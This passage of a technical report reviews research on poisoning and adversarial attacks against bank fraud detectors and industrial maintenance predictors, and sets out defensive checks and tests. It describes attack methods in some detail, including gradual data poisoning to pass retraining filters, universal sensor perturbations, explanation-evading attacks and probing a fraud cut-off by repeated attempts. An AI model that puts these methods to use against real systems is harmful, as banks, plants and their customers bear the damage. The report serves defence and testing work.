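Spectral Signatures, which looks for records with unusual internal patterns, failed in more than three quarters of the tests. On census data, an outlier detector called Isolation Forest found none of the 520 poisoned records. Removing most of the neurons in certain layers, followed by brief retraining, cut the trigger's success rate on the card data to 0.15% in one network but left it at 91% in another. On the census data, full retraining after a change in the data cut the success rate to 19% in one network, but it stayed at 99% in another.

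A card thief cannot normally plant such a backdoor. A bank would be at risk if it bought a trained model, paid another company to train one, took labelled records from an outside supplier or trained a shared model with other institutions. An insider could also plant a backdoor. The person using the trigger must be able to produce it through the payment form, but CatBack changes the model's columns directly. A realistic test should therefore limit the trigger to mutable features.

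An attacker who can edit labels may not need a backdoor trigger. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) cites an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut fraud recall from 88% to 47%. Unlike a backdoor, a drop this large should show up in an ordinary test if the test labels are clean.

### Sensor archives, repair logs and rare failures

False data injection can poison a maintenance model as a side effect. If an intruder hides a bearing's wear for three months, the false readings stay in the sensor archive after the breakdown. A model later trained on that archive may learn that healthy readings can come just before a failure, and so raise false alarms or rely less on that sensor.

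Repair logs supply many of the labels. A contractor paid per repair could record sound parts as worn and train the model to order replacements early. One wrong failure date makes the label wrong in every row for that part, because remaining useful life is the failure cycle minus the current cycle. If a part failed at cycle 200 and somebody changes the log to 230, all 200 rows for that part overstate its remaining life by 30 cycles.

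Failures are rare, so one false history can strongly affect a model's predictions. One altered history among 20 recorded failures is 5% of the evidence. A model that averaged all 20 equally would overestimate remaining life by 1.5 cycles, but one that relied on the most similar past failure could be wrong by the full 30 cycles.

*Multi-Fault Diagnosis Of Industrial Rotating Machines Using Data-Driven Approach* (2022), a review, lists poisoning among the four attacks with the most industrial impact, but Habibollahi Najaf Abadi tested only evasion. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes a close industrial parallel to the bank's retraining problem. Its detectors predict sensor values and raise an alert when the prediction errors stay large for a whole sequence of readings. Operators retrain them only on data that raised no alert, so the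 attacker has to shift the readings gradually. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular later attack without disturbing the detector's normal operation.

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted backdoors in models that detect and locate faults, with electricity networks as a main application. They report success with 10% of the training data poisoned. An outsider would struggle to alter 10% of a large sensor archive, but would need to alter only two records to poison 10% of a training set of 20 failure histories.

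Predicting remaining life is a regression task, so the model outputs a number. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, poisoned linear regression models for health care, loans and property, and proposed a defence that removes the training points the model fits worst. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) concerns attacks that get past such defences. None of these experiments poisoned a model of remaining useful life, so they show that poisoning one is plausible, but not how many false records a plant could tolerate.

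Shared training gives attackers another way to poison a model. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (2025) applies federated learning to aircraft engines, with participants exchanging model updates instead of raw records. A dishonest participant could send a harmful update, and the others could not inspect the records behind it.

### Checks before each retraining

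The following checks suit both banks and plants unless stated otherwise. They cost far less than investigating a poisoned model already in service.

1. Compare old records with a read-only copy of the previous training set. List every past reading, label and repair date that has changed, and find out who changed it and why. This catches later edits but not records that were false from the start.

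2. Give labels time to arrive. A bank can measure how long customers take to report fraud and treat more recent payments without an alert as unlabelled, not as genuine. Waiting makes the model slower to learn new kinds of fraud, so the bank should test several delays.

3. Search for campaigns as well as odd records. Even at the highest poisoning rate in Paladini and colleagues' tests, about 0.043% of transfers, a random sample of 1,000 would contain a poisoned one only about 35% of the time. It is more efficient to group accepted payments by customer and recipient, then review new recipients who receive repeated and growing sums. A plant can look for a sensor that slowly moves away from related sensors.

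4. Compare the new model with the current one and with a trusted version from several rounds ago. Each retraining in the invented example moved the cut-off by €40 to €63, which might pass as normal drift, but the total was €151. Run all three models on the same trusted cases. Review the payments that only the new model accepts, starting with the largest, or the machines whose estimates have crossed the alert limit.

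5. Retrain without one source at a time, such as the newest batch, a data supplier or a repair contractor. If leaving out a small source changes many decisions, examine its records before using them.

6. Look for triggers in the fields an outsider can control. Compare the share of fraud labels from each supplier, then put combinations that are unusually common in one supplier's data into known frauds and count how many now pass. Compare a bought model with one trained on the bank's own records. No search can cover every combination, so a clean result lowers the suspicion without removing it.

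7. At a plant, check every new failure record against the removed part, the invoice and the stock list. Failures are few enough to check by hand, and each one affects many labels.

8. Decide before the tests which results will stop the release, and keep the previous model ready for use. If the current model may already be poisoned, go back to the last version whose training data passed these checks.

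## Testing a maintenance predictor with altered sensor readings

An intruder can alter sensor readings while a model is in service without having access to its training data. The damage depends on what the intruder controls, so it makes sense to test the easiest attacks first. These range from shifting a few sensor readings without any knowledge of the model to using the model's gradient to rewrite every reading in the window. If the simple shift is enough to hide a failing machine, the plant has a problem to fix before it runs more elaborate tests.

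### Shifting three sensors without knowing the model

In their 2019 study of NASA's simulated engines, Mode and colleagues altered the readings from 3 of the 21 sensors, two temperatures and a pressure, without using gradients or a surrogate model. Every attack began at cycle 130, when they assume wear starts on an average engine. A continuous attack lasted until the end of the engine's life, and an interim attack stopped after 20 cycles. Each had two versions, one that added a constant 0.02% to the readings and one that added a random amount between 0.01% and 0.05%.

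The table gives the RMSE, in cycles, over 37 engines for a GRU and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short patterns in the readings.

| Network | No attack | Interim, constant | Interim, random | Continuous, constant | Continuous, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 5.4 | 17.6 | 19.3 | 35.4 | 43.8 |
| CNN | 7.5 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 139.2 |

A third network, an LSTM, came between the other two. The random version did more damage in every case, but this doesn't show that randomness helps an attacker, because the random changes may also have been larger. If they were spread evenly, they averaged 0.03%, 1.5 times the constant shift.

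The percentages also make the changes look smaller than they are. If a temperature stays between 641 and 645 degrees for an engine's whole life, adding 0.05% raises it by about 0.3 degrees, or 8% of the range that contains all the information about wear.

The results for engine 17 show the direction of the errors, which RMSE does not. Under the continuous attack, the GRU and LSTM estimates jumped to around 200 cycles while the engine's true remaining life kept falling, to below 100. Maintenance staff could have concluded that the engine needed no attention. The CNN's estimate jumped above its value at the start of the engine's life. Mode and colleagues expect that staff would probably mistake this for a fault in the engine or the software, so the attack might be easiest to detect on the CNN, the network with the largest error.

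The interim attack on the same engine lasted only 20 cycles but distorted the estimates for more than 45. A test therefore has to continue until the last false reading has left the model's input window.

Window length affected robustness as well as accuracy. Among four GRUs with windows of 60 to 90 cycles, the 80-cycle model was the most accurate without an attack, with an RMSE of 5.4, compared with 6.9 for the 70-cycle model. But the 70-cycle model was the least affected by attack. This difference could be due to chance in training, since there was only one result for each length, but a plant can easily repeat the comparison on its own model.

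An attacker who knows nothing about the model might shift a sensor the wrong way and trigger an early repair. A tester can allow for lucky guesses by trying every combination of three sensors and directions. With 21 sensors, there are 1,330 ways to choose three and eight ways to shift each trio up or down, which makes 10,640 short runs. The worst result shows what a lucky or well-informed attacker could achieve, and the average shows what an attacker guessing at random should expect.

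### Gradient attacks on a whole window

*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) replaces the blind shifts with two gradient attacks, FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), on the same three kinds of network. Both attacks change all 14 sensors whose readings vary. BIM works like the PGD attack described earlier. In the paper, BIM takes 100 steps of 0.003, for a total budget of 0.3.

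The table shows the RMSE in cycles. The figures for direct attacks are calculated from the percentage increases in the paper. In the last column, the attacker computes the changes to the sensor readings on one of the other two networks and uses them against the target. The table gives the higher of the two resulting RMSEs.

| Target | No attack | FGSM, direct | BIM, direct | BIM, from another network |
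|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.9 | 26.2 | 39.1 | 31.1 |
| LSTM | 5.8 | 19.5 | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| GRU | 5.8 | 17.0 | 31.5 | 24.1 |

The transferred attacks caused between 71% and 86% of the extra error that direct ones did, so keeping the model secret would have protected these engines only a little. The choice of surrogate still mattered, as changes computed on the CNN raised the GRU's error to 24.1, while those computed on the LSTM raised it to 18.7. All the networks learned from the same NASA data. An attacker targeting a real plant would instead have to train the surrogate on recordings from a similar machine.

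Both attacks increase the model's error, so they can raise or lower an estimate. For engine 4, the CNN's estimate fell from 132 cycles to 97 under FGSM and 78 under BIM, which would bring a repair forward. The paper's example of the opposite error is unreliable. An estimate of 125 rises to 176 and 250, but the paper lists these increases as 14% and 20% instead of 41% and 100%, and gives two different engine numbers for them.

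Engine 17 is again the most worrying case. The GRU's estimate stayed almost flat until cycle 104 under FGSM and cycle 129 under BIM, then began to fall. Mode and Hoque point out that a maintenance engineer could take the flat line to mean that the engine was healthy and decide that no work was needed. That is plausible, but the same group's earlier study puts the average start of wear at cycle 130, so a flat estimate before then may be misleading about the engine's age without hiding much damage. Safety depends on the estimate in the last few dozen cycles, when an alert would be due.

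The budget of 0.3 is also hard to interpret, because the paper does not specify how it rescaled the readings. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would allow a shift of 30% of a sensor's whole range. Yan, Yang and Qiu (2021), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms*, used much smaller budgets, measured in each sensor's standard deviations. They had full access to the model, a CNN, and attacked it with BIM on another of NASA's engine datasets. Its RMSE rose from 15.6 cycles to 20.5 at a budget of 0.025, 29.6 at 0.045 and 38.8 at 0.065. Small changes can therefore cause serious errors, at least if the attacker can alter every reading.

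The same paper tests a fault detector for a chemical plant with 52 measurements. An LSTM predicts the next readings from the previous 120, and the detector raises an alarm if the prediction errors are unusual. Yan and colleagues altered faulty runs to look normal and normal runs to look faulty. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.94 to 0.88 at a budget of 0.00025 and to 0.62 at 0.035. The last value is not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, but it reflects both missed faults and false alarms.

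### Vibration features and the choice of classifier

Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's 2021 bearing study tests whether an attack designed on one model also works on models of other types. The data come from a real motor on a test rig, with faults made deliberately in the bearings. A classifier labels each bearing as healthy or as having a fault in the inner ring, the outer ring or the balls. The simulated attacker knows the twelve vibration features and has similar training data, but doesn't know which classifier the plant uses. The attacker trains a neural network as a surrogate and applies FGSM to it.

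The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. These are the scores at a budget of 0.05 for the classifiers with published figures:

| Classifier | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Small neural network | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Decision tree | 1.00 | 0.91 |
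| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.96 | 0.52 |

A seventh classifier, a linear support vector machine, also lost performance. The only classifier that did not was k-nearest neighbours, which gives each record the most common label among the stored records most similar to it.

That result likely arose because a change of 0.05 in each of twelve features moves a record by a distance of only about 0.17, so its nearest neighbours may well stay the same. All the records also come from one rig, and the training data may contain near copies of the altered ones. A plant with a different motor would not have that advantage. The attack was designed on a neural network, so the study doesn't show how well k-nearest neighbours would withstand an attack designed for it.

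At a budget of 0.03, the attack made the random forest label 498 of 658 healthy records as ball faults and often confuse inner-ring with outer-ring faults. But the forest labelled only 3 of 3,693 faulty records as healthy. The small neural network made that mistake 4 times and the decision tree once. The attack therefore caused many false alarms in the random forest but failed as a suppression attack on all three models. Operators worried about missed faults should repeat the test with "healthy" as the attacker's target.

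As a remedy, Habibollahi Najaf Abadi used the most basic form of adversarial training, altering 20% of the training records with FGSM at a budget of 0.03 and retraining the classifiers. The retrained classifiers scored better under attack at every budget from 0.01 to 0.05, but they were tested only against FGSM, the kind of attack used in training.

### Why a live data stream is harder to attack

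The gradient attacks on engine predictors start from a complete window of readings. In a working plant, the attacker would have to read the current window, compute the gradient on the model or a surrogate, and replace the readings before the model uses them. Each new reading changes the window, so the attacker would have to repeat these steps every time one arrives.

Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021) say in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* that this is difficult because the attacker needs uninterrupted access to the data and a lot of computing power. Computing power matters more when readings arrive faster. The simulated engines add one row of readings per flight hour, which leaves plenty of time to calculate a gradient, while a vibration sensor that takes 12,000 readings a second leaves far less.

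Overlap between windows is a harder problem. With an 80-cycle window, the reading from cycle 100 affects 80 estimates. The best change to that reading may be an increase for the estimate at cycle 100 but a decrease for the estimate at cycle 101, and an attacker at the sensor can send only one value. To alter the reading differently for each estimate, the attacker must have access between the stored window and the model and be able to rewrite readings from the past 80 cycles.

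### How one change can work on every window

A linear model shows why an attacker might not need a fresh calculation. Take a window of 30 cycles, the length that *ConfGuard* uses, with readings from 14 sensors. That gives 420 inputs. Suppose the model multiplies each input by a weight, the weights have an average absolute size of 0.7, and the attacker may change each input by 0.1. If every change goes in the direction that raises the estimate, the total shift is

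420 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 29.4 cycles

The altered readings make an engine with 20 cycles left appear to have 49.4. If the plant orders a repair when the predicted life falls below 30 cycles, the attack prevents that order. The same 420 changes work on every window because a linear model's weights don't depend on the readings.

Basak and colleagues found that a single set of changes, which they call a universal perturbation, can work on most windows even though neural networks are not linear. To build it, the software starts with no change and goes through the training windows one by one. If the current change does not make the estimate at least 10% too high, the software finds the smallest addition that would, adds it, and trims anything above the budget. It makes up to three passes through the data. The attacker computes the perturbation in advance and later only has to add the stored numbers to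 the live readings.

The tests used 80-cycle windows from NASA's engines and a perturbation budget of 0.01, or 1% of each sensor's range. An attack counted as successful if the model's estimate was more than 10% above the true value.

| Target | Changes computed on | Estimates more than 10% too high | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No attack | 28% | 15% |
| LSTM | LSTM | 87% | 48% |
| LSTM | GRU | 85% | 47% |
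| GRU | No attack | 21% | 14% |
| GRU | GRU | 82% | 44% |
| GRU | LSTM | 81% | 44% |

Between 21% and 28% of estimates were already too high before the attack, so the attack itself added about 57 to 61 percentage points. That is still a large effect for such a small perturbation budget. The changes also transferred almost perfectly from one network to the other, although the two networks, both supplied pre-trained by Mode and Hoque, are closely related.

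Basak and colleagues chose a relative threshold because even a small overestimate can be dangerous near the end of an engine's life. But an attack that meets this threshold may not cause a missed repair. An estimate of 23 cycles for an engine with 20 left counts as a successful attack, yet it would still trigger an alert set at 30 cycles.

A universal perturbation requires no live calculations, but overlapping windows are still a problem. The perturbation contains a separate number for each sensor at each of the 80 positions in the window, so a reading needs a different change each time it moves to a new position. An intruder at the sensor could avoid this only by using the same offset at every position, which weakens the attack.

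In the linear example, suppose that for each sensor, 20 of the 30 weights are positive and 10 are negative, all of size 0.7. A constant offset of 0.1 then moves the estimate by only 0.7 cycles per sensor, because the negative weights cancel half the effect of the positive ones. Over 14 sensors the shift is 9.8 cycles, so the engine with 20 cycles left appears to have 29.8, and the repair goes ahead. If the intruder can rewrite the stored window but controls only three sensors, the shift is 6.3 cycles. A test report should therefore give separate results for an intruder who can rewrite the window and one who can only send each reading once.

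### Attacks that choose their moment

Attacking only some of the time also reduces the work. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attack a CNN that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. The attacker knows the model but sees only recent data. At each step, a second model predicts a range for the next value. The attacker alters the input, using a gradient method, only when this range is among the widest 10% or so of recent ranges.

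On two datasets, this attack altered fewer than 10% of the time steps and produced an error up to 2.42 times as large as that of a rival method. The rival method comes from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2024), which tested attacks on electricity and hard-disk data. That method normally attacks every time step, but in this comparison it had a similar limit on the number of attacks and no information about the ranges.

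The factor of 2.42 does not measure how much harm the attack adds, because Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues count the error only at the attacked steps and do not report what it would have been there without an attack. They describe the chosen moments as those when the model is most confident, and write that a wider range means more confidence. A wider range normally means less confidence, as their own account of volatile periods implies. The attack may therefore look effective partly because it picks moments, such as peaks in demand, when the forecast would have been poor anyway. A fair comparison would measure the error at the same steps with and without the altered data.

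The best time to attack a maintenance predictor is probably when its estimate approaches the alert limit. An intruder with a surrogate model could leave the data untouched for months until then, so there would be few false readings to find. But occasional changes have less effect when the input window is long. If the attacker alters one cycle in ten in the linear example, only 42 of the 420 inputs change and the estimate moves by 2.9 cycles instead of 29.4. A tester should try both a short, continuous attack near the alert limit and scattered changes, and record how many cycles each one delays the alert.

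### Whether the altered readings fit together

The engine studies rely on NASA's simulator. The chemical plant in the study by Yan and colleagues is also simulated, although they describe both cases as real-world applications. The bearing data are real but come from a laboratory. Every study also lets the attacker write values directly into the data, at points that vary widely in how hard they are to reach.

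| Attack | What the attacker alters | Knowledge of the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind shift (Mode and colleagues) | 3 of 21 sensors | None | Three sensors or their data link |
| Gradient attack (Mode and Hoque) | Every varying reading in the window | The model or a surrogate | The stored window, at every estimate |
| Bearing attack (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi) | 12 calculated features | The features and similar training data | The software after the feature calculation |
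| Universal perturbation (Basak and colleagues) | Every varying reading in the window | The model or a surrogate, in advance | The stored window, at every estimate |
| Selective attack (Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues) | Under 10% of time steps | The whole model | The live data, with time to compute |

Physical links between sensors also constrain how readings can plausibly be altered. Yan and colleagues note that sensor readings depend strongly on one another and on earlier readings, but their attack limits the change to each reading separately, so it can raise a pressure and leave the related temperature unchanged. They conclude from plots that the changes are "most likely undetectable in real world operation". The plots show only whether each curve looks normal on its own. The other engine studies also offer little evidence of stealth beyond similar curves.

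A check between sensors can catch such a change only if it is large enough to stand out from measurement error. When an ideal compressor raises the pressure of air from 1 bar to 8, the temperature rises from 288 to about 522 kelvin. If an intruder reports an outlet pressure 1% too high, the measured temperature will be about 1.5 kelvin lower than that pressure implies. That mismatch would be obvious with a sensor accurate to 0.2 kelvin, but could go unnoticed with one accurate to 2 kelvin. A worn compressor also departs from the ideal relationship, and the maintenance model uses these sensors to detect such faults, so the check has to distinguish them from tampering.

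To include this in a test, the plant can predict each sensor's reading from the others on clean data, record how large the errors normally are, and discard attacks that produce larger ones. As with loan records, applying the limit while the attack is running is better than filtering the results afterwards. In the bearing test, the tester should alter the vibration signal and let the software recalculate the twelve derived features.

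Replaying old readings, as Stuxnet did, passes most of these checks without any mathematics. An intruder who controls all the sensors can send data that the same engine produced 100 cycles earlier, and those readings are consistent with each other because they are real measurements. Replay therefore belongs among the basic tests, alongside the blind shift.

### Interference with the sensor itself

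An attacker may also be able to change a sensor's reading without touching the data. Many vibration sensors contain a tiny mass on a spring, and sound near its natural frequency can make the mass move. A cable between a sensor and its electronics can act as an aerial, so a strong radio signal adds a false voltage. In both cases the false value is already present when the system digitises the reading, so encrypting the data link does not help.

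The maintenance studies contain little direct evidence of sensor tampering. Mode and colleagues cite work in which a forged satellite signal gave a device a false location. They also cite an article suggesting that a sonic device might have interfered with a sensor in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. That suggestion should be disregarded, because accident investigators traced the crashes to faulty angle-of-attack readings and the aircraft's control software, not to sabotage. Mode and colleagues' own scenario follows a US government alert that someone with physical access to an aircraft could attach a device to its internal data network and inject false readings, including engine data.

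Physical interference usually gives an attacker cruder control than a gradient attack requires. Sound or radio waves might add an offset, extra noise or a false tone to one sensor. They are unlikely to produce the 1,120 separate small changes, across 14 sensors and 80 cycles, that make up the universal perturbation on NASA's engines. The blind shifts in the 2019 study are closer to what physical interference can produce.

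Engineers can safely test the effect of electromagnetic interference on a spare sensor in a laboratory. They measure how far interference of a realistic strength moves the reading, then add the recorded errors to old data and run the model on the altered data. Industrial electronics normally go through interference tests already, and the results are a useful starting point. But those tests cover accidental disturbances, while an attacker would choose the frequency that affects the sensor most.

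### Whether an engineer would notice

Some maintenance systems include an explainer, a program that runs alongside the model and highlights the sensors and times that contributed most to its conclusion. One might reasonably expect an attack to produce a strange explanation, which would lead an engineer to look more closely.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail. Its attack, TSEF, tries to make a classifier choose a particular wrong class while the explanation stays on the part of the signal that justified the right one. An ordinary gradient attack changes nearly every reading slightly, which tends to scatter the explanation over the whole record. TSEF finds a few short stretches that strongly influence both the predicted class and the explanation. It then strengthens or weakens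 certain frequencies within those stretches, so the signal changes smoothly. No reading may move by more than 10% of the record's range.

The table gives results for one of the explainers, TimeX++. The match score is the PR-AUC of the highlighted points against the expected region, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Attack | Chosen wrong class reached | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated signals (LowVar) | Random changes | 1% | 0.79 |
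| Simulated signals (LowVar) | PGD | 85% | 0.26 |
| Simulated signals (LowVar) | TSEF | 85% | 0.85 |
| Heart recordings | PGD | 95% | 0.64 |
| Heart recordings | TSEF | 95% | 0.71 |

On the simulated signals, PGD left a clear trace in the explanation, but TSEF did not. After TSEF, the explanation matched even better than after random changes that hardly ever altered the prediction. On heart recordings, the difference between the two attacks was much smaller because the explanation already matched fairly well after an ordinary attack. An engineer who looked for strange explanations to detect attacks might have missed either one there.

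Wang and colleagues did not test their attack on machine data, and they assume the attacker knows both the classifier and the explainer, which few intruders at a plant would. Their result is still a good reason not to treat an explanation as an independent check, because the explainer uses the same false readings as the model.

A forged explanation usually matters more in a false-alarm attack than in a suppression attack. An engineer may study the explanation for an alarm before stopping a machine, and a convincing one could lead to an unnecessary repair. In a suppression attack, the machine appears healthy and there is no alert, so nobody opens the explanation unless the plant also reviews healthy machines, and the attacker gains little by forging it. The engineer is more likely to notice an odd trend, such as an estimate of remaining life that jumps from 100 cycles to 200 without a repair.

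A plant can test whether its engineers catch altered readings. The engineers receive a mix of ordinary and altered cases, without being told which are which, and decide what work to order. Some see only the model's estimate, some also see the explanation, and some see the raw trends and a reading from an independent instrument. The set should include machines that look healthy but are about to fail, in roughly the small proportion that staff would see at work, because people who expect an attack in every second case look much harder than they would on a normal shift.

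## Protecting a fraud detector

Every protection for a fraud detector causes missed frauds, false alarms or delayed payments each day, but helps only when somebody attacks. A bank therefore has to compare the measures by these everyday effects as well as by how well they stop an attack. Some measures change the model, and others limit what a thief gains by evading it.

### Relying on inputs the attacker cannot change

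The more a detector relies on inputs that a thief cannot change, such as the age of the customer's account, the less the thief gains by altering the others. When Zeng and colleagues kept the attack from changing such inputs in FraudBench's online payment data (IEEE-CIS), it lost almost all of its effect on the neural network. They did not change the model, so a bank has this protection only if thieves really cannot change those inputs.

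A bank can test its detector by taking known frauds, setting every input that a thief could change to the customer's usual value, and recalculating the derived features. The share of these frauds that the detector still catches shows how well it would perform against a thief who imitates the customer perfectly.

Reducing the weight of a few changeable inputs may achieve nothing if the attacker can still make another easy change. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) concludes that raising the attacker's costs improves robustness only when it removes the cheapest ways to evade the detector. Suppose a thief can get a payment accepted in any of three ways, which cost €5, €200 and €1,000. If the two higher costs rise to €10,000, the thief still pays €5. Raising the lowest cost to €300 forces the thief to spend €200. The paper's phishing figures would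 need checking on payment data, but this argument does not depend on the kind of fraud.

The main objection to relying on fixed inputs is that it reduces ordinary accuracy. In the loan-default competition described earlier, a model that ignored every changeable input ranked borrowers noticeably worse than an ordinary boosted-tree model. Fixed inputs can also be unfair to some honest customers. If a new account counts heavily against a payment, the bank will stop more payments from people who have just joined. A reasonable compromise is to keep the changeable inputs but limit how far they can lower a score. For example, common boosted-tree software lets developers require that a score never falls when the number of recent payments to new recipients rises.

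Banks can also get inputs from each other. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) tests a system in which banks share scrambled device fingerprints from confirmed frauds to help find rings of connected fraudsters. With ten banks, 39 of the rings' payments took place after another bank had confirmed the ring. The banks caught 19 of these when working alone and 28 when sharing, with no increase in false alarms. Across all ring payments, sharing raised the proportion caught by 2.7 percentage points.

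That test assumes banks confirm a fraud one day after the payment, which is optimistic because many frauds take a week or more to discover. The system also needs an exact match between fingerprints, so it would find no match if criminals bought a new victim's fingerprint for each fraud, as Genesis Market's customers could.

### Hardening the model

Zeng and colleagues also compared defences for their neural network at the usual budget of ε = 0.1. They used the repaired and frozen attack described earlier on three datasets and the unconstrained attack on the European card data. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack, with the standard deviation over three runs.

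| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.316 ± 0.004 | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.108 ± 0.001 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 ± 0.033 | 0.453 ± 0.023 | 0.367 ± 0.034 | 0.030 ± 0.008 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 ± 0.033 | 0.577 ± 0.052 | 0.326 ± 0.013 | 0.093 ± 0.015 |
| European card data | 0.598 ± 0.262 | 0.580 ± 0.225 | 0.572 ± 0.300 | 0.794 ± 0.074 |

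Adversarial training made a large difference only on the Lending Club loan data. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov it added 0.041 and 0.076, not much more than the variation between runs. The results on the European data vary too much to support any conclusion.

The hardened Lending Club model scored 0.316 under attack, slightly above the undefended model's 0.308 without an attack. The IEEE-CIS figures show the same pattern. Training on altered records may have improved the models in general, or the attack may have worked badly on them, since it takes only ten steps and follows the gradient of the model's output, which adversarial training can flatten. The hardened models' scores without an attack would help to distinguish these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues don't publish them. A bank that uses adversarial training should measure its own model's score without an attack, then repeat the attack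 with more steps and with a method that doesn't use gradients.

Clipping replaces any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. It failed because the attack moves each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations. An amount that starts 2 standard deviations above average ends between 1.9 and 2.1, so clipping leaves it unchanged. But clipping does alter genuine extremes, and an unusually large payment may be the best sign of fraud. This could explain the drop from 0.501 to 0.326 on Sparkov.

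The ensemble column cannot be compared with the others, and it is not evidence for or against combining models. The other three columns cover the neural network alone, while the ensemble combines that network with XGBoost and logistic regression. Zeng and colleagues describe the column as a comparison between models but do not say which attack produced its figures. The gradient attack does not work on XGBoost, and their list of experiments includes no other attack that froze the immutable inputs. The IEEE-CIS figure of 0.030 is also odd because it is lower than the 0.063 that the same kind of ensemble scored under an unconstrained random search, and an attacker with fewer options should normally do less damage.

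Other ways of hardening a network have a mixed record. Some developers penalise a model during training if small input changes greatly affect its output. Others use distillation, which trains one network with knowledge taken from another so that small input changes affect its output less. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) note that a later attack broke distillation, which is a good reason to test any new defence against an adaptive attacker.

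FraudBench includes no hardened versions of boosted trees, which many banks use. The best evidence for hardening trees comes from the Milan group, which trained XGBoost on imitation frauds. This nearly eliminated the model's losses to attackers with limited knowledge but increased false alarms. For models that read payment histories or networks, filters and adversarial training helped against the attacks used in testing, but none of those studies tried an attack designed to defeat the defence.

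### What a credit study found about losses

In a December 2025 study, Baviskar tried to express the damage from an attack in money. The study discusses fraud and credit, but its results cover only a neural network that predicts loan default. The attacker had full access to the model and used PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

| Measure | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.735 | 0.658 |
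| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss on all loans | 15,071 | 15,841 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes | 53,814 | 54,192 |

Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual default rates, and the losses are in notional units. Expected loss is each borrower's probability of default multiplied by the share of the loan lost in a default and the amount owed, added up across borrowers. It rose by about 5%, but the lender's real losses would probably not rise by the same amount. The probabilities appear to be the model's own predictions, in which case the total rose because the altered applications looked riskier on average, whereas a dishonest applicant wants to look safer. To measure the harm, a lender should attack only the applications of borrowers who later defaulted, then add up the real losses on those it newly accepts.

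According to the abstract, adversarial training recovers "a substantial amount" of what the model lost. It raised the area under the curve from 0.658 to 0.666 under attack and from 0.735 to 0.743 without one. The attack therefore still lowered the hardened model's score by about 0.077, as it had before, and the improvement under attack came from better ordinary performance. The calibration result is stronger, because calibration error under attack fell from 0.081 to about 0.03. This matters more to a lender that uses the probabilities to set prices than to a bank that only ranks payments for review.

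Baviskar also proposes an early warning based on explanations, which tracks the inputs that contribute most to the score and prompts an investigation when these change, even if accuracy has not yet fallen. The paper reports such changes but gives no figures, and it does not test how often legitimate changes in customers' behaviour would trigger the same warning. The study's reporting method is more useful. It saves the attack settings, confidence intervals and costs at each cut-off in a form that a reviewer can reproduce, and any bank could adopt it for its own tests.

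### Limiting what each attempt reveals

An attacker who learns by trial and error needs to make attempts and see the results, and a bank can restrict both. Card systems already do this to some extent through automatic checks and delayed blocks. Lunghi and colleagues plausibly argue that such obstacles hinder an attacker, but they did not measure how much each one helps.

Whether a bank limits attempts or refusals matters as much as how many it allows. Suppose the cut-off for a certain payment lies at one of 64 possible amounts. An attacker who can try again after every refusal can find it in six attempts, because each answer halves the range. A limit of 20 attempts a day would not prevent this. The search can take up to 11 attempts if the bank blocks the card at the second refusal, and up to 63 if it blocks the card at the first. A real detector is more complex because its cut-off shifts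 with each card's history, and an attacker with many cards can risk more refusals. Blocking cards at the first refusal would also block honest customers after one false alarm, unless they can quickly prove who they are.

Hiding the score is sensible but may not be enough. Square Attack uses the model's scores, while HopSkipJump needs only its decisions. On IEEE-CIS, Square Attack reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.037 and HopSkipJump reduced it to 0.060. On Lending Club, the figures were 0.179 and 0.185. Hiding the score therefore does little to weaken an attacker who can send unlimited queries. The comparison is rough, because the HopSkipJump figures come from only one or two runs and it may have changed the inputs more than Square Attack did.

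Delaying the answer is more useful where the payment allows it. A shop needs a decision on a card within moments, but a bank can often accept an ordinary transfer instruction and release the money later. Refusals should have the same wording and delay whichever control caused them, so that an attacker cannot tell whether a fixed rule or the model refused the payment. Honest customers then get less explanation, but staff can still tell them the reason once they pass an identity check.

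To detect probing, a bank has to look for patterns across cards and accounts. A fraudster who uses each card once leaves no pattern on any single card, but the attempts may share a device, a recipient or a shop, and their amounts may rise or fall in steps. Attackers can respond by making fewer attempts, and some published attacks already limit their queries. The fraud studies described so far report no detection rate for this kind of monitoring, so a bank would have to measure it by adding simulated probing to its own past data.

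These limits don't affect an attacker who doesn't need to probe. The Milan group's black-box thief, using a surrogate model, got most of the submitted payments past the random forest without any earlier attempts. Limits on feedback are therefore useful alongside a robust model but a poor replacement for one.

### Protecting the payment itself

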